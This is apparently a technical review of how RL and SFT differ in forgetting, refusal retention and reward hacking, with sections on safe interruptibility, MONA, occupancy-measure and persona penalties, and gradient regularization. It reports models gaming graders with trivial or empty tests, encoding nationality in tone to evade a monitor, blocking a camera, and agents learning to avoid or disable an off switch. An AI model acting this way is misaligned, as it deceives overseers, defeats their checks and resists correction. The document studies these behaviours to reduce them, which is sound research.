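$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the term before it is zero when $q = p(\cdot \mid S)$. So the closest policy that is always correct is the current one with its wrong responses removed and the rest scaled up. RL moves towards this target because it samples from the current policy and reinforces the responses that pass. SFT moves towards the responses in its data, which may be unlikely under the current policy even if they are correct.

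For example, suppose the toy network gives an image an 80% chance of being even, spread equally over the five even digits. Removing the odd digits raises the probability of each even digit from 16% to 20%, which moves the policy $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$ nats. One of the SFT datasets labeled every even image "0". Learning that rule moves the policy $\log(1/0.16) \approx 1.83$ nats, over eight times as far, with the same accuracy.

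Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating the RL step leads to the correct policy closest to the starting model. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies has a geometric property that neural networks generally lack, so for real models the result is a tendency, not a guarantee. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple linear classifier. Even when every demonstration is correct, SFT also fits the demonstrations' style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

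A second difference between RL and SFT is that RL also pushes the policy away from wrong responses. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science task to separate the effects of the two differences.

| | Learns only from correct responses | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh responses from the policy** | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| **Fixed responses from elsewhere** | SFT | SimPO |

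The two methods in the top row reached the same task performance as the two in the bottom row with much less KL divergence, and they preserved more of the model's old abilities. The source of the responses affected these results, but whether the method also learned from wrong responses did not. The simpler method in the top row amounts to SFT on the model's own latest correct answers, so the algorithm's name can be misleading.

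### A rival account

Chen and colleagues also credit fresh responses, but they explain the benefit through the direction of the KL objective. If $\pi^*$ is the target policy, SFT minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi)$ and RL with a KL penalty minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The usual intuition is that SFT should forget less, because RL's objective lets a policy concentrate on one peak (mode) of $\pi^*$ and miss the others.

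One test of the intuition that SFT forgets less than RL used bell curves, with one peak of the target standing for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy had only one peak, the intuition held. By the time the policy had mostly learned the new task, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak and RL had lost 0.70. When the policy started with two peaks, RL forgot less. It moved its second peak to the new task and left the old one almost unchanged, whereas SFT took probability from the old peak and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Language models can do many things before fine-tuning, so the version with two peaks is probably more realistic.

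The learning rate makes even this toy result harder to interpret. SFT forgot the old peak at a rate of 0.15, but at 0.01, the rate used for RL, it failed to learn the new task. Chen and colleagues tested no rates in between. RL also began to forget when they moved the new task further from where the policy started.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a similar model with two peaks and proves that SFT on new data alone leaves no weight on the old peak. RL keeps the old peak, but the objectives differ, since RL's target explicitly includes the old behavior and SFT's doesn't. SFT can also avoid severe forgetting in the same model if the training mix includes some old data.

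Chen and colleagues' experiments with language models are harder to dismiss. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic game called Countdown. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, SFT raised its MMLU score by 9.4 points and lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 14.6, while GRPO raised its MMLU score by 8.4 points and lowered the others by an average of 0.2. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

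One of their baselines seems to contradict the oracle test. In Self-SFT, the starting model writes five responses to each prompt and then trains on the correct ones. By the formula above, these come from the closest correct policy, so Self-SFT should forget very little. Yet the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on MMLU after Self-SFT and only 0.3 after GRPO. Self-SFT also moved it 39.3 nats from the starting model, compared with 4.1 for GRPO. Self-SFT gained about as much as GRPO on the target tasks, so learning them didn't require such a large move. Training probably overshot its target by repeatedly fitting a fixed sample at a high learning rate ($10^{-4}$). When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new responses at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting went away.

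### Where KL predicts poorly

KL was a weaker predictor of forgetting in these experiments than in *RL's Razor*. Across all the models, methods and tasks that Chen and colleagues measured, the correlation between the two was 0.52 (a linear $R^2$ of about 0.27). GRPO always had the lowest KL and the least forgetting, but KL didn't reliably predict which kind of SFT would forget more. On MMLU, the smaller Qwen model lost more with Self-SFT (14.0 points at 3.0 nats) than with ordinary SFT (11.9 points at 9.2 nats).

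Some of the weakness comes from pooling different tasks. On Countdown, GRPO moved the small Llama model by 70.6 nats of KL without causing any forgetting. A KL of 3 nats on one task can therefore do more damage than 70 nats on another, so KL is at best a guide within a single task.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report a case where the RL model forgot less than the SFT model despite a larger KL. They found that RL preserved more of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the original model had relied on. But they measured KL on the old tasks, not the new one, so this doesn't directly test Shenfeld and colleagues' rule. They also ran RL on only one small model, starting from its SFT version.

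### SFT with gentler settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the idea that SFT has to cause forgetting. They revisited SFT's worst result from Chen and colleagues' experiments, which came from training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MMLU. In the original runs, the model lost 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT and none after GRPO. With a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size, SFT matched GRPO's score on MMLU and caused essentially no forgetting, averaged over three seeds.

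Chen and colleagues had found that Self-SFT couldn't reach the same target score with a lower learning rate. Joshi and colleagues may have gotten a different result because they used smaller batches, which allow more updates in each pass through the data, so small steps can add up.

Researchers usually choose the settings that score best on the new task, which also biases the comparison against SFT. On a tool-use task, the best-scoring setting caused severe forgetting, while another scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use and 9.27 points higher on old abilities. A researcher who tested only the first setting for forgetting would conclude that SFT causes severe forgetting.

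Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which a model writes its own responses and learns from a copy of itself that has been shown the correct demonstration. When they tuned both methods for the new task and the old abilities together, SFT was highly competitive. Self-distillation was less sensitive to its settings, but the wrong ones could still cause severe forgetting. This suggests that training on a model's own fresh responses makes forgetting easier to avoid but isn't strictly necessary. Joshi and colleagues didn't redo the frontiers in *RL's Razor*, so RL may still have an advantage there over well-tuned SFT.

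KL helps explain why one fine-tuned model forgets more than another, but not why RL tends to reach the same task score at a lower KL. That tendency comes from the algorithm and its data, because RL's target stays near the current policy while SFT's demonstrations can come from anywhere. In the toy task, RL and SFT forgot about equally at equal KL, as expected if only optimization strength mattered. Developers usually care more about the comparison at equal task score, where RL forgot less unless someone found better demonstrations or gentler settings for SFT.

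### Do refusals follow the same curve?

A low KL on mathematics problems doesn't guarantee that a model still refuses harmful requests, because it doesn't directly measure how the model responds to them. *RL's Razor* didn't test refusals. Chen and colleagues included two safety tests, one with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and one with harmful requests, but their main results average these with three other tasks. Joshi and colleagues included the same two tests among nine categories. If a model lost 20 points on both and nothing elsewhere, the average across all nine would fall by only 4.4 points.

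In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Mistral and several sizes of Qwen2.5 to be safe, then fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics with various learning rates, numbers of passes and types of weight update. For a given starting model, safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL from the safety-trained model grew, though not necessarily at the same rate. Helpfulness dropped sharply at around 0.3 nats per token, and larger models lost less on both scores. The decline may not always be smooth, since the safety score in Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs fell slowly and then suddenly collapsed.

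The curve also depends on how the model first learned to be safe. Sabbaghi and colleagues developed a variant of GRPO called FRPO, which tries to keep the reward high for every policy within a certain KL of the trained one. For each prompt, this amounts to replacing the average reward with

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\lambda$ puts more weight on the worst responses. For example, suppose one policy always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the formula gives the first policy 0.9 and the second only 0.45. The second policy is fragile because later training needs only to make its existing bad responses more common.

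Across 48 fine-tuning settings for Mistral, models trained for safety with FRPO kept higher safety scores than models trained with ordinary GRPO, even at similar KL. The FRPO model also learned the later task about as well. After fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, it solved 56.2% of them, compared with 55.5% for the GRPO model. KL alone therefore can't predict how many refusals a model will keep after fine-tuning.

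RL can also remove many of a model's refusals, even when the training task is harmless and has a checkable reward. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) used GRPO to train two models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The models differed in the text they had seen near the end of pretraining, which was apparently ordinary web text for the first and safety-related text for the second. Both improved from near zero to about 59% accuracy, but the first model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the second's by 6.1. These results don't show whether RL or SFT is safer, because there was no SFT run on the same task.

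A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one safety-trained model on the same mathematics problems, some with SFT and some with RL, at many settings, and plot refusals against KL. If all the runs fell on one curve, RL would protect refusals only by moving the model less. If the RL runs kept more refusals at the same KL, RL would have an advantage that the existing experiments on general skills don't show.

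## Which safety differences remain at equal optimization strength?

If stopping the less safe algorithm earlier or training it more gently could not reproduce a safety advantage, that advantage is evidence against the view that only optimization strength matters. Few experiments test this directly. The best candidates for such an advantage are algorithms that learn different things from the same experience, and methods that change the objective or the shape of the penalty.

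### Learning to avoid the off switch

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked whether an RL agent learns to avoid human interruptions. They imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If these shutdowns count as part of the task during training, staying indoors becomes the better option for the robot, although the designers value the outdoor work more. A robot could also learn to disable its off switch.

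Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an algorithm called Q-learning has this property and that a close relative, Sarsa, doesn't. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, which estimate the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. After each step, both algorithms move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

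$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. If an operator overrides that action, only Sarsa's target changes.

The proof for Sarsa uses an example with two states and $\gamma = 0.5$. In state 1, action $a$ pays 1 and leads to state 2, while action $b$ pays 0.9 and stays put. In state 2, $a$ pays 1 and $b$ pays 0, and suppose that both lead back to state 1. An operator interrupts the agent on half of its visits to state 2 and forces it to take $b$. With enough training, the two algorithms reach these values:

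| State and action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, action $a$ | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| State 1, action $b$ | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| State 2, action $a$ | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| State 2, action $b$ | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Q-learning ignores the interruptions and values action $a$ in state 1 at $1 + 0.5 \times 2.0 = 2.0$. In state 2, Sarsa's updates use the values 1.9 and 0.9 equally often, for an average of 1.4, so it values $a$ in state 1 at $1 + 0.5 \times 1.4 = 1.7$. That is less than its value of 1.8 for $b$, so it stays in state 1, where nobody interrupts it. The same equations show that Sarsa avoids state 2 once the chance of interruption exceeds 30%.

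Both algorithms have finished learning here, so the difference can't come from stopping one of them early. While the interruptions continue, Q-learning's policy is worth about 1.67 from state 1 and Sarsa's is worth 1.8, so by this measure Q-learning optimizes less. More training wouldn't close that gap, because Q-learning is solving the task without interruptions.

The proof applies to small environments in which the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the probability of interruption can approach one but never reach it. It also assumes that an interruption overrides the agent's action. If a shutdown looks like a feature of the environment, as rain does to the warehouse robot, a Q-learning agent will learn to avoid it too.

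A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When an operator forces an action, the update uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether such a simple fix exists for policy-search methods, which include PPO, GRPO and RLOO.

### Two algorithms in a grid world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested the prediction with neural networks. It compared Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, with A2C, a policy-gradient algorithm that learns from its own current behavior. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step. The direct route crossed a tile that had a 50% chance of halting the agent for the rest of the episode. A short detour led to a button that stopped the tile from halting the agent.

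A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't, as the theory predicted. Both trained for a million steps with 20 seeds, and the researchers dropped the worst quarter of the runs. The comparison holds training length fixed, but not the reward earned or the tuning. A2C's exploration settings varied between environments, while Rainbow's settings mostly stayed the same.

Pressing the button raises the expected reward, but poor optimization is unlikely to explain why Rainbow didn't press it. In four other tasks, Rainbow and A2C both earned high rewards by gaming the reward function. For example, they took a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and they tampered with their own observations of some tomato plants instead of watering them.

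The result depended on implementation details. Leike and colleagues changed Rainbow's code so that when an interruption replaced a move to the left with a move up, the algorithm learned from the move up. Without this change, it would have attributed getting stuck to "left", the action it had chosen. They also switched off Rainbow's usual practice of adding up the rewards from several consecutive actions before each update, which makes the algorithm learn partly from what its own policy does next, as Sarsa does. A standard version of Rainbow might therefore have behaved less safely.

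Another task reversed the ranking, so neither update rule is safer in general. The agent could drink whisky on its way to some gold, but drinking made its later moves much more random. In Leike and colleagues' experiment, ordinary Rainbow drank the whisky, while a version that used Sarsa's update avoided it and earned more. Q-learning's target is calculated as if the best action will follow, so it doesn't account for the agent's drunkenness, for the same reason that it doesn't account for interruptions. The proxy and true rewards were identical in this task, so the safer agent was also the one that optimized better.

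Çağatan and Zhao took their grid worlds from this collection. Their prompts gave the language models only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, so the models had to learn from experience what earned reward. Models trained with GRPO exploited the rewards in the supervisor and boat-race tasks, as A2C and Rainbow agents had nine years earlier. In those tasks, the flaw in the reward seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm.

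### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Offline RL learns from a fixed record of past actions and their results. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline RL can produce good behavior even when the reward is completely wrong. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, mostly on simulated robots. In some runs they replaced every reward with zero or a random number, and in others they reversed the sign of the true reward. On several datasets for a one-legged hopping robot, an algorithm called ATAC still did much better than the policy that had collected the data. In a few cases, it did better with a wrong reward than with the true one.

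Part of the explanation is pessimism. An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens, so many offline algorithms assume that anything absent from the data will turn out badly. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ stays within the data}.$$

If every reward is zero, only the constraint matters.

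The other part is what the data cover. Recordings of the hopping robot stop when it falls, so the longest recordings usually show the best hopping, and the robot has to stay upright to remain within the data for long. A pessimistic agent looks ahead and avoids recordings that are about to end in a fall, but ordinary imitation may follow them because it copies one action at a time.

The protection fails when the data contain many ways to survive, some of them bad. Every recording of the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, lasted 1,000 steps, so staying within the data did not show how to run well. In one half-cheetah dataset, the recorded behavior ranged from useless to nearly expert, and performance fell as the supplied reward moved further from the true one. Datasets that mixed the behavior of several policies also gave less protection. Protection also depends on the algorithm. One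 called CQL failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking robot.

Collecting more varied data can therefore make an offline agent better when the reward is right and worse when the reward is wrong. If the data itself favors harmful behavior, even a correct reward might not produce the right behavior.

Li and colleagues suggest measuring the data's contribution directly. Let $\hat{J}^*$ be the estimated best possible true reward, and $J_{\text{worst}}$ the lowest true reward among agents trained with zero, random and reversed rewards. Their score is

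$$\frac{\hat{J}^*}{\hat{J}^* - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

when the denominator is positive, and infinite otherwise. If the best possible reward is 100 and the worst of the three agents earns 80, the score is 5. If that agent earns nothing, the score is 1. A high score is a warning that an algorithm may do well on the dataset without using the reward at all.

These experiments compare offline algorithms with each other and with imitation, and include no online algorithm at equal optimization strength. The agents trained on reversed rewards clearly optimized less as measured by the proxy reward, because a robot that hops well scores very badly when good hopping loses points. But stopping an online run early is unlikely to reproduce their behavior. An untrained robot falls over, and a reward for hopping badly does not encourage it to hop well at any point in training.

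The protection doesn't extend to every method that uses fixed data. DPO's loss has no comparable assumption that unfamiliar responses are bad, and Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO can move probability to responses absent from its data. Training a language model offline is therefore not a safeguard by itself. Li and colleagues did get promising results on simulated safety tasks by deleting every recorded step that incurred a safety cost and running two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. The agents performed about as well as the best specialized method for each task and generally incurred little safety cost, except on tasks that involved moving in circles.

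### Rewarding one step at a time

An online method can also change which rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, targeted gaming that takes several steps, where an early action sets up a later payoff. Ordinary RL credits each action with all the reward that follows it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

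$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}.$$

The overseer judges steps by their expected results, without seeing what actually happens. If a strategy works for reasons the overseer can't recognize, its later success never reinforces the steps that led to it.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. To use invented numbers, suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.09 for correctness, and the code then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the trivial ones. Ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with both rewards, which total 0.69 for thorough tests and 1.09 for trivial ones, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA credits that step with only the correctness reward, which is 0.09 in both cases.

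Ordinary RL learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. Its training reward was higher than MONA's, but its code did worse on thorough tests the model never saw. Both methods received the same feedback, and the researchers ran each with ten seeds.

In another experiment, the model reviewed loan applications by first rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality, then making a decision from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL learned to convey nationality indirectly, by describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary RL model's performance dropped sharply, while the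 MONA model's stayed the same. They ran each method with five seeds.

This test is more informative than matching the two models on their scores. A model that always follows cash flow is right 70% of the time, and so is one that follows nationality on 40% of the applications and guesses on the rest, since $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Changing the nationality on the applications would tell them apart.

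In the language-model experiments, Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods over training, not at equal KL or equal training reward. MONA's lower training reward is expected because it doesn't try to maximize total reward. The results would be stronger evidence against the idea that optimization strength alone explains the safety difference if MONA's code also beat the best earlier checkpoint of ordinary RL on the thorough tests.

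A third experiment addresses the objection that MONA was undertrained. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, which is supposed to end the episode. If the agent first blocks a camera with a box, the episode continues and it can collect a second point. The researchers used value iteration, which computes the best plan for a chosen number of steps ahead. With good approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did the task properly. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. The one-step agent had fully optimized its own objective, so this result is more convincing than the short and possibly undertrained runs in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

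Lengthening an agent's horizon doesn't simply strengthen its optimization, though a one-step horizon could still be called a form of weaker optimization. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

MONA's main drawback is that it can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. How much this hurts performance depends on the approval. MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn, and it does at least as well as a human expert if the approval equals the future reward that the expert would earn. In the grid world, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when approval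 was noisy, but at some horizons it still solved the task without hacking. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think people can still detect and fix most gaming.

The method also doesn't stop a model from cheating in a single step, for instance by writing code that looks up the expected answers to its tests. The approval also mustn't depend on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and based the approval on how well that decision scored. The gaming returned, because the model learned to pass on the nationality through the tone of its summaries.

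In an auction task, the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach two agents to collude and MONA to prevent it. The agents explored collusion under ordinary RL but never settled on it, so they ended up bidding the same honest way under both methods. A method that removes an incentive to game the task shows no advantage if agents trained with the method it is compared with never exploit that incentive.

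### Penalizing where a policy goes

Farquhar and colleagues object to KL penalties because a policy's distance from the original policy has no direct connection to how dangerous it is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps a penalty but changes how distance is measured.

The usual penalty compares the probabilities of the actions that two policies choose. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. This matters when one action has lasting consequences. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and the original policy makes a certain wrong turn at the first step 1% of the time. A new policy always makes that turn and otherwise chooses the same actions. The KL divergence between their actions is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats at the first step and zero afterwards, so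 it averages only 0.046 nats per step. But the new policy visits almost all of its states 100 times as often as the original did, so the KL divergence between the visited states is about 4.6 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1,$$

where $x$ is a state and an action. It penalizes large increases in rare behavior much more heavily. Two changes with the same KL show the contrast:

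| Change in a behavior's frequency | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 70% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |

A KL penalty treats these changes as equally large, although the second looks much more like the discovery of an exploit.

The chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee about the true reward. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ across the states and actions that the original policy visits. Measure each reward in standard deviations from its average there. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new policy can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

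$$\text{gain in true reward} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy reward} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right).$$

For example, suppose $r = 0.8$ and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. The true reward must then rise by at least half a standard deviation if $\chi^2 = 1$, but the formula does not guarantee any increase if $\chi^2 = 4$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the matching penalty strength as $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation. A more accurate proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty, though a developer would have to estimate $r$.

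Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and in training a language model on preferences. In all four, optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to a lower true reward than the original policy's. The penalties on visited states led to a higher true reward than the usual action penalties. In some environments, the researchers had difficulty finding any strength at which an action penalty prevented gaming and still allowed a meaningful improvement. Results tended to depend less on the penalty's strength with chi-squared penalties than with KL penalties, and chi-squared penalties often led to a higher true reward.

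The study compared penalties over a range of strengths but didn't match policies on KL or proxy reward. Testing a range is better evidence against the strength-only explanation than one run of each penalty would be, because if the new penalties only weakened optimization, an action penalty of the right strength should have done just as well. The lower sensitivity to penalty strength is also useful in practice, because developers can't see the true reward when they choose that strength.

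These results may matter less for a chatbot that gives a single answer. If the whole response counts as one action, the only state is the prompt, which the policy can't affect. Penalizing actions is then the same as penalizing visited states, so the only remaining choice is between KL and chi-squared. Gao and colleagues studied this kind of setting when they found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. An agent that browses websites or edits files can change what it encounters next, so the new penalties could matter more there.

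### Holding a different prompt steady

A penalty's effect also depends on which prompts it covers. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why behavior learned under one system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's message) often spreads to others. They propose that language models have a default persona, which is the assistant they portray without special instructions, and that this persona also influences their behavior under other prompts. Their method trains the model under one system prompt and penalizes changes in how it responds with no system prompt.

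They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on programming problems. The grader called a function named run_tests but accepted a version written by the model, so a model could earn full marks for wrong code by supplying an empty test. The table shows the results on 150 new problems, averaged over three seeds, under the system prompt used to train the three GRPO runs.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
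|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with the default-persona penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated hacking but also most of the improvement in programming. The default-persona penalty kept most of that improvement and almost eliminated hacking. The difference in hacking between the default-persona penalty and plain GRPO is far too large to be noise, since the standard deviations between seeds were 0.4 and 7.8 points. The default-persona penalty's advantage over the ordinary penalty is less certain, because the 3.5-point gap in correct solutions has a standard error of about 2.4. However, its accuracy was also higher under the three other system prompts the researchers tested.

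With the default-persona penalty, true programming performance was almost as high as without it, but proxy reward was much lower. Under plain GRPO, about 95% of responses earned full marks, either as correct solutions or as hacks. With the penalty, only about 44% did. Measured by proxy reward, the safer model was optimized much less.

Early stopping might still achieve the same thing. Plain GRPO may have had an earlier checkpoint that solved about 44% of the problems and hadn't yet found the exploit. Deng and colleagues, who used the same reward values in similar programming tasks, showed that the order of the problems alone can greatly delay hacking. Zhao and colleagues stopped training after 200 updates, so the penalty may have only delayed the discovery of the exploit.

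Their fine-tuning experiments make this more plausible. When they trained the same model on demonstrations of reward hacking, the penalty didn't reduce hacking under the training prompt (74.2% with the penalty, 69.0% without), but it cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. The penalty therefore limits how far an exploit spreads but doesn't stop a model from learning one that the training data demonstrate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it works better in RL because the model rarely samples the exploit, so RL has little to reinforce.

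The comparison with the ordinary KL penalty also doesn't match optimization strength. Both penalties had a weight of 0.05, but they apply to different prompts, so they may not restrain the model equally. Zhao and colleagues varied the weight of their own penalty from 0.01 to 1. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% at every weight, except under a prompt that openly encouraged it, and larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. Testing the ordinary penalty over a similar range would show whether a smaller weight could also prevent hacking without losing the gains.

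### Steering away from sharp peaks

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues take another approach in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They let the policy move as far as it likes but discourage it from settling where a small change in its weights would greatly change the reward. Their objective is

$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) - \gamma\, \|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

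where $\phi$ stands for the model's weights, $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The idea is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. A judge model might reject a wrong answer in plain text but accept the same answer with unusual formatting. The two answers are nearly equivalent, so their true rewards should be close, and a large gap between their scores is a sign that the judge is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on how badly the proxy predicts preferences:

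$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $L\delta$ is the most that two similar answers can differ in true reward, and $P$ is the share of sampled pairs whose answers are similar but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward. With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the proxy's loss must be at least 0.013 nats higher than the true reward's.

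In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters learned grade-school math from the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. The judge had the correct answers, but the model still learned to fool it. The gradient grew just as the hacking began, and the true reward collapsed. The new penalty prevented the collapse and produced a better model. It also beat a KL penalty in training on human preferences, where GPT judged the responses, and it kept a model from focusing too much on formatting when simple rules graded its math. The same theory may explain why periodically resetting the reference model works well. Ackermann and colleagues found that these resets also lead to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate.

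This method can replace the KL penalty entirely, so it is harder to dismiss as a way of keeping the policy close to its starting point. But these comparisons measure which method reached the higher true reward, not how much each one gamed the proxy at equal KL or equal proxy reward. A gradient penalty could also slow learning. The strength-only explanation would fail here if the new method reached a higher true reward than the unpenalized run's peak before it collapsed.

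The theory also has gaps. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models choose between discrete tokens. It also doesn't cover rewards that are wrong over a wide, flat region. For example, a reward model that gives slightly more credit for every extra word has no sharp peak, but a policy can still exploit it by padding its answers.

The penalty also weakens once a policy gives the same exploit almost every time. Its responses then all earn nearly the same reward, so the gradient is close to zero and so is the penalty. The penalty must therefore have most of its effect while the policy is still finding the exploit. As with the default-persona penalty, much longer runs would help show whether gradient regularization stops the policy from finding the exploit or only delays it.

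## How should a fair comparison be run?

A comparison of algorithms A and B can estimate either the total difference in gaming or the difference at equal optimization strength, and the two may have opposite signs. The total difference is how much more often B's finished model games than A's when each algorithm runs as people usually run it. A developer choosing a default recipe wants the total difference, because a model that games more is worse for them even if the only reason is that B optimizes harder. A researcher who asks whether A resists gaming wants the difference at equal strength.

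Pearl (2013) draws the same distinction in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, using the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect, including any effect of the aspirin, measures how much the drug helps people as they actually behave. Deciding whether doctors should encourage aspirin during the treatment requires the drug's effect at a fixed dose of aspirin. In a comparison of training algorithms, the choice of algorithm corresponds to the drug and optimization strength to the aspirin.

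### What matching can remove or create

Suppose labs with bigger models tend to choose GRPO, and bigger models game less. Pooling published results from different labs would then make GRPO look better at reducing gaming than it is. Model size is a confounder here because it affects both the choice of algorithm and the gaming rate. Comparing models of equal size removes this error.

Optimization strength is usually a mediator, because the algorithm affects how far training gets, and that affects gaming. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) explains that holding a mediator fixed blocks the part of the effect that passes through it. Matching on strength therefore gives the wrong answer to the developer's question, although it is what the researcher needs.

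It can mislead the researcher too if something unmeasured affects both strength and gaming. Cinelli and colleagues give the example of birth weight. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of nonsmokers, but among babies with a low birth weight, those of smokers die less often. A nonsmoker's baby must have a low weight for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. So the reversal probably doesn't mean that smoking protects small babies.

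Luck in finding an exploit can cause the same problem. Suppose A and B each find the exploit in half of their runs, the exploit adds 0.2 to the proxy reward, and B is better at learning the real task.

| Final proxy reward | Runs without the exploit | Runs with the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only.*

Among the runs that end at 0.8, all of A's use the exploit and none of B's do. Matching therefore creates the largest possible gap between the two algorithms, even though they find the exploit equally often.

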